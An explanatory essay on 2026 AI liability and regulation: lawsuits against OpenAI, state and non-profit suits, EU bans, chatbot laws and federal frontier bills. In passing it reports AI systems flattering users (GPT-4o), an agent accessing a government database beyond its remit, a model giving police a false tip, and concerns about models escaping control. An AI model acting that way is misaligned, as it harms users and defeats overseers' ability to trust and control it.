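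Chat logs can help show whether a product caused harm, because few other products record both what the victim wrote and how the product responded. The choice of cases matters too. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) helped the family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, sue OpenAI. The lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no emotional or family cause. If they are right, OpenAI could not use the defence it used against the Raines, but the absence of another known cause would not prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

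A company may know about one danger from its product but not another. Federal judge Richard Seeborg noted, when he refused to pause a case about a murder-suicide, that OpenAI might have known different things about the risk to users and the risk to others, the Daily Journal reports. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

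### States that sue over safety claims

State governments can avoid part of the causation problem. If they prove that a company misled consumers about safety, they can usually win penalties without showing that the product killed a particular person.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, and it wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. It alleges that ChatGPT gave information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and the second is that it collected children's data without proper consent.

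The eight states cite several company decisions as evidence that the image of safety was false, including OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it had promised for safety research and the sycophancy of some models. OpenAI's public admission that it got the GPT-4o launch wrong could therefore be used against it, even though such candour is useful to everyone else. But a general statement that a company cares about safety is hard to prove false, so the states will do better if they can match a specific claim, such as an age rating, with internal evidence that staff knew it was wrong.

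Besides money, the eight states want a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September Florida asked its court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models until it added safeguards, and that state policies should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

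### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they want the court to declare unlawful:

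- recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The non-profits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health or property of the public. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the break-in at Hugging Face and press reports of other incidents, including reports that an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government health database and that an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police a false tip. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

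These statements make it hard for the companies to deny that they foresaw the danger. They are much weaker evidence that a particular model will cause a disaster unless a judge intervenes, because Amodei's figure covers all AI, including systems that companies outside the case might build.

The plaintiffs first need standing, the right to bring the case. Private parties can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so long as an organisation spent the money on its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit.

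Public nuisance is less certain. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. In a more recent case against PepsiCo, a trial judge allowed a nuisance claim over the production and sale of a lawful product, and in January 2026 the appeal court refused to review that decision immediately, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the claim. The non-profits can cite both cases, but the refusal sets no precedent, and the lead paint was already in people's homes, whereas most of the harm in their suit has yet to happen.

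The requested freeze on five companies may itself be the largest obstacle. Courts can stop a specific danger fairly easily. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked after his former girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A freeze would require a judge to define frontier AI, monitor secret research and weigh the loss of future medicines against the risk of catastrophe, and it would not bind the companies' other rivals. Many judges would leave such a decision to lawmakers. A narrower order, such as requiring companies to cut off internet access during hacking tests, would be easier to justify and enforce.

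The companies also face a legal risk if they slow down together. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit alleging that four of them broke competition law by coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. If a court ordered the slowdown, they would have a defence that a private agreement doesn't give them.

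### Evidence that the company controls

Before trial, American plaintiffs can use a process called discovery to demand internal documents and question employees under oath. This could reveal who approved a feature, what the tests showed and whether the company rejected a safer version. Sharkey considers discovery one of the main benefits of product liability. Suits over medicines have exposed dangers that regulators missed, and the threat of such suits encourages makers to keep monitoring their products after release.

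Ramakrishnan fears the opposite, that liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Both effects are plausible. Ignorance is not a complete defence to negligence, but a written warning that executives ignored can turn an ordinary claim into one for punitive damages. Companies therefore gain from looking for risks if they intend to act on what they find, but may prefer not to know if they intend to launch anyway. Evidence of risk matters most in companies that would launch anyway, and the fear of lawsuits is least likely to produce it there.

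Europe has tried to reduce the advantage of hiding evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It states that software, including AI, is a product, and it doesn't require claimants to prove fault. They still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive helps them in several ways:

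- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A maker remains responsible for defects that arise from later updates, or from a failure to provide security updates, while the product is under its control.
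- A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of use.

A company can in most cases avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence depends on what could have been known, not on what the company knew, so refusing to run tests shouldn't help. Under these rules, a company in OpenAI's position before the GPT-4o launch would gain little from having no test for sycophancy, since a rival had built one more than two years earlier.

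The directive leaves out many harms that AI systems cause. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. A woman shown undressed in a fake image that Grok posted publicly would have to show more than humiliation, although she might have a claim under privacy law. The directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. Companies may argue that this exclusion covers a chatbot's words, which would bring Conway's problem to Europe. The directive doesn't apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so some publishers of open weights will escape liability under it.

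### Disasters too large to pay for

Damages deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If it cared only about that loss, it would not spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk. Multiplying the damages would not help, because the original damages would already bankrupt the company.

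Compulsory insurance can correct this for ordinary accidents, because insurers charge riskier companies more and may inspect them before agreeing to cover them. But the November complaint quotes Anthropic's registration statement, which the company filed with American regulators to sell shares to the public. The statement warns that a catastrophe involving AI could be so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Companies list unlikely dangers in these documents partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is. It does suggest that insurance would work for the first few billions of damage but not for the worst cases.

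The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for dangerous decisions before a catastrophe, while they still have money. If a system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. A company whose AI agents broke into another firm's servers might then pay for more than the repairs. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and under current American law most couldn't award such damages without proof of malice or something close to it.

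Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that liability alone is inadequate for the most advanced AI. Government institutions or neutral experts would also need the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

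## Bans, approval and disclosure required by law

Courts usually act after a company has hurt somebody, whereas a statute can regulate the decision to build a capability. A ban forbids the company to build it. A duty to assess and disclose lets the company decide but requires it to look for dangers and report them. An approval rule requires a regulator's permission before a finished model goes on sale, and an emergency power lets the government stop a model that is already running.

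### What a ban can name

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited a short list of practices since February 2025. For example, a company may not build a face recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

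Lawmakers can define what they forbid by naming a capability, a purpose or an effect.

| The ban names | Example | How a company might get round it | What it might catch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability | Chatbots that could foreseeably encourage a child to self-harm | Argue that nobody could have foreseen it | Nearly every general chatbot, because users can coax it into misbehaving |
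| A purpose | Apps meant for undressing people | Sell the app as an ordinary photo editor | Very little |
| An effect | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Blame other causes, or never measure the harm | A design whose harm its maker couldn't have predicted |

In 2025 California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless a chatbot was not "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. The second behaviour is sycophancy, so the bill might have covered children's use of the GPT-4o update. But any large language model will sometimes flatter a child, and no developer could prove otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it could lead to a total ban on children using these tools.

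The AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban was in force when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, although regulators couldn't yet fine anyone for breaking it. Regulators would not have had to prove that OpenAI intended harm, but they would have had to show that the flattery was a purposefully manipulative technique and that it changed what users did. OpenAI had no measurements of either, and a side effect of a reward signal hardly counts as a purposeful technique.

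The Act exempts military systems, so its bans don't apply to software such as Maven. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) describes the HALO Act, a US bill that would legally limit the use of AI in lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance and require a clear chain of command. Congress would then set some of the limits that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over in contract talks.

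### The European ban on undressing tools

The EU's newest AI ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, can cover a system because of its purpose or its capabilities. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using the system to produce such material.

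Because the rule covers foreseeable outcomes, a company can't avoid it by calling its product a photo editor. The company also has to correct misuse that it sees or that people report. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the safeguards. xAI would have struggled to meet this standard, because Grok's "spicy mode" allowed full nudity and the press had been reporting on the edits since May 2025.

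Yet many of the pictures Grok made may fall outside the ban. An edit counts as manipulation only if it exposes more of someone's intimate parts or changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. When researchers counted Grok's images in the winter of 2025–26, they included pictures of people in underwear and swimwear, and a bikini covers those parts even if the woman never agreed to be shown in one. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft and could clarify what counts as "intimate parts".

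American law has a similar gap. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. But it too covers nudity and sexual conduct, not revealing clothes. The removal duty began in May 2026, months after the surge on X.

Lawmakers had some reason to stop at nudity, because a ban on images of people in revealing clothes would affect swimwear shops. They could instead have banned companies from offering to remove clothes from a photograph of someone who hasn't consented, whatever the result shows. Even the present wording may block some lawful uses, because a provider that can't check consent will probably refuse to make nude pictures of anyone, including adults who want pictures of themselves. It's also unclear how the ban applies to open-weight image models. A provider is responsible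 for outcomes that don't require "significant technical modification", and people may disagree about whether switching off a filter on a downloaded model is significant.

Enforcement will be harder against small operators than against X. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two maximum fines, as Jarovsky notes, so an undressing app with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

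NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the day after the ban began that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites. One day is too short to judge the ban, but an operator outside Europe may ignore the fine. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading through their services, which is probably a more promising approach.

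### Companion chatbots and minors

Most American rules for companion chatbots restrict features rather than ban the product. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater. New York has required a similar procedure for suicidal users since November 2025, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

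These requirements are modest. Character.AI already reminded users after one hour in December 2024, and less than a year later it concluded it had to bar minors from open-ended chat. Washington State's House Bill 2225 more specifically prohibits chatbots from using tactics on minors such as excessive praise meant to foster attachment, and simulated loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave. Researchers could check compliance by repeating an earlier audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues. A company could still switch to an unlisted tactic, such as hinting at a secret, which kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

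The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. It defines a companion by what the company designed it to do, such as simulate friendship or therapy. So OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is not a companion because it was designed to help with tasks, even though some people use it as a friend.

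The SAFE KIDS Act, a milder bill introduced in June 2026, would require protective design and parental settings, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The co-sponsor's announcement, *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks* (Office of Sen. John Curtis), names "unhealthy emotional dependence" among the dangers. Meta's staff had asked for parental settings, but managers had refused, according to the messages in New Mexico's lawsuit.

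None of these rules would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the GPT-4o update to adults. Lawmakers may have left this gap deliberately, since a law against flattering adults would require regulators to judge what a chatbot says to people who are free to seek bad advice elsewhere.

### Duties to assess and disclose

Besides banning some practices, the AI Act normally requires a developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model to test it, assess and reduce "systemic risks", keep it secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such a model, restrict it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most leading American developers, though not Meta, also signed at least the safety chapter of a voluntary code, which commits them to sending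 the AI Office a risk report by the time a model goes on sale.

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, which could cover a chatbot that feeds the delusions of thousands of people. But the code concentrates on weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so OpenAI could probably have released the flattering version of GPT-4o with an honest report that did not mention flattery.

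Europe already had a suitable rule for Grok. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. Independent auditors check their compliance, and fines go up to 6% of worldwide turnover. X left Grok out of its reports. Vergnolle adds that the reports addressed the protection of minors mainly through age checks and controls on access to the platform, and questions whether Europe needs new provisions when it could enforce the ones it has.

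The Commission's failure to decide the Grok case in ten months supports that criticism. But the new ban should be easier to enforce in one respect. A regulator can test an editor to show that it produces forbidden pictures, while a case about risk assessment can turn into a long argument over which services a company should have included.

Three American states regulate developers of the most capable models. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 came first, in January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer has to:

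- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, by the time it releases a new frontier model
- regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

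SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. This protection would have been little help to the OpenAI testers who found GPT-4o slightly off. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. That definition excludes a chatbot that harms 80,000 people in separate incidents, as well as an image editor that makes fake nudes of people.

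Mythos Preview can break into every major operating system, so it could plausibly cause a billion-dollar incident. SB 53, which was in force when Anthropic built the model, required the company to report on the danger, but Anthropic could still have used the model as it liked or sold it to everyone.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue risks a fine of $1 million for a violation in California and up to $600 million in Europe. But publicity can matter more than the fine, and a company that ignores its published framework gives plaintiffs and reporters evidence to use against it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI policy in other states and abroad.

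Disclosure laws only partly address the objection that regulators know less than the companies they regulate, because the company chooses what to test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it would have had no result to disclose. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on "institutional faith". The same applies to a company's report on its own model. An outside auditor helps if the auditor may ask which tests are missing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) goes further and supports placing independent monitors inside the companies.

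Most disclosure duties also begin only once a model is finished, after the company has decided what kind of AI to pursue. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the federal government's AI testing centre track how well AI systems do AI research. Its sponsors present it as a response to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by AI company employees. The bill would inform the government about progress towards self-improving AI without slowing that progress.

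### Approval before release

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House. But the proposals have become much stricter. The three leading bills, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

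| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | A Democratic senator | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | A Democrat in the House |
| Before release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who does the testing | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations |
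| Limits on how fast AI improves | Not addressed directly | The government could require them | Not addressed directly |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act would cover companies' earliest decisions about a model, since its evaluators would test the model before the company used it internally. The government could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), violators would face civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. That emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

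An approval rule needs a standard of evidence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) used the same thresholds as California, 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident, and required the risk to be "foreseeable and material". It didn't specify how likely a material risk has to be. For example, if a model had a 2% chance of causing $40 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $800 million, and reasonable officials could disagree about whether to block it.

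If the later bills keep a definition of this kind, they would give regulators no grounds to stop releases like the GPT-4o update or Grok's image editor. Updates like GPT-4o's would also be hard to license in practice, because OpenAI changes ChatGPT every few weeks. A licence that covers only new models would miss these updates, but if the regulator reviewed each one, it would have to make dozens of decisions a year for a single product.

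Approval would have mattered more in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, than in April, when it voluntarily restricted Mythos. Under the MONITOR Act, the government and Anthropic would have argued about the safeguards before the launch, with test results available, instead of after the government had cut off foreign users. Reviewers might still have missed the technique Amazon's researchers found, but a review should at least have made the government explain what it wanted.

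Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the way the Trump administration already works. It would therefore matter who does the formal reviewing. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to one of its own offices. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer might reasonably worry that officials would use approval to punish a company for its politics. Written criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

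Critics also say that regulation protects large companies from new competitors. The cost of compliance doesn't grow much with a company's size, so a $5 million audit takes 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue but only 0.025% at one with $20 billion. Lawmakers have tried to meet this objection by exempting smaller firms. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the July FRONTIER Act required audits only of developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Few start-ups spend that much. But a cheap model can still be dangerous, and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, so such exemptions could become a serious gap.

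Large companies can also benefit by helping to write the rules. Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Anthropic called these "sensible policies".

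Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. For example, the government's June order on Fable 5 would probably have failed the draft's standard, at least with the reasons the government gave, and Anthropic was the company that order had hurt. That doesn't make the standard wrong, since more than 40 security specialists also thought the order was a mistake. But the word "imminent" could stop the government from acting in time against a model whose misuse will take months to organise. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes.

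Another common objection is that the law may not bind rivals abroad. This objection is strongest when those rivals have caught up and much weaker when a model is well ahead, as Mythos Preview was in April. Anthropic said rivals had already matched what was shown in the demonstration that led to the June order. Some foreign developers also face rules. China has required most public chatbots to pass a government security assessment since 2023, although its rules deal largely with political content. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells there, but they bind Google and X far more effectively than the anonymous owner of an undressing site.

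### Voluntary promises and existing powers

The White House has so far preferred voluntary agreements to legislation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments under the Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

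Arranging the Accord took months less than passing a statute would have, and it includes SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It came too late to affect the decisions on GPT-4o, Grok and Mythos. An auditor inside OpenAI in April 2025 might have asked why the launch review had no test for sycophancy. But an auditor who finds a problem can't stop a launch, and the Accord has no penalty for a company that launches anyway.

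A voluntary promise can also acquire legal force through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without any new law. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have is deceiving its customers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

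To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. This test suits GPT-4o better than any of the frontier laws do, because it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and users could hardly avoid a change that OpenAI had described only as subtle improvements. The FTC would still have to prove the injury, which is as difficult for a regulator as it is for a bereaved family.

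The test could also cover Grok. In 2015 the FTC used its powers against a man who published intimate pictures of women without their consent, even though they were not his customers. The test is much less useful for Mythos, because Anthropic restricted the model and no injury is on record.

The FTC's main weakness is that it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. It has to obtain an order first, which can last 20 years, and can then fine the company only if it breaks that order.

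The FTC's willingness to act also changes with its leadership. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, and barred the company from selling that feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, saying it burdened innovation in AI.

### Acting early or late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, a problem that underlies most of these disputes. Early on, a government can easily change a technology but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

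The EU has legislated both too early and too late. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them later. Its ban on undressing tools, by contrast, took effect eleven months after Grok's surge, when much of the damage had already happened. American lawmakers have also waited for events before acting. According to LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking capabilities had moved her to back a federal bill. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes another bill, unveiled days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

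Early rules can require things that nobody yet knows how to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's plan for federal rules, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods "that do not yet exist". A law can still create demand for these methods, but until they exist, a company may comply by running tests that show very little. Delaying rules is also risky. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay its biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

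Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, that would mean asking for the strongest evidence before a company does something it can't undo, such as publishing the weights of a model with a new and dangerous capability. A chatbot's personality or a public image editor needs less scrutiny in advance, as long as the company measures the harm and a regulator can quickly order it to switch the feature off. No regulator in Europe or North America had ordered xAI to switch off Grok's image editor before the company introduced its own block in January.
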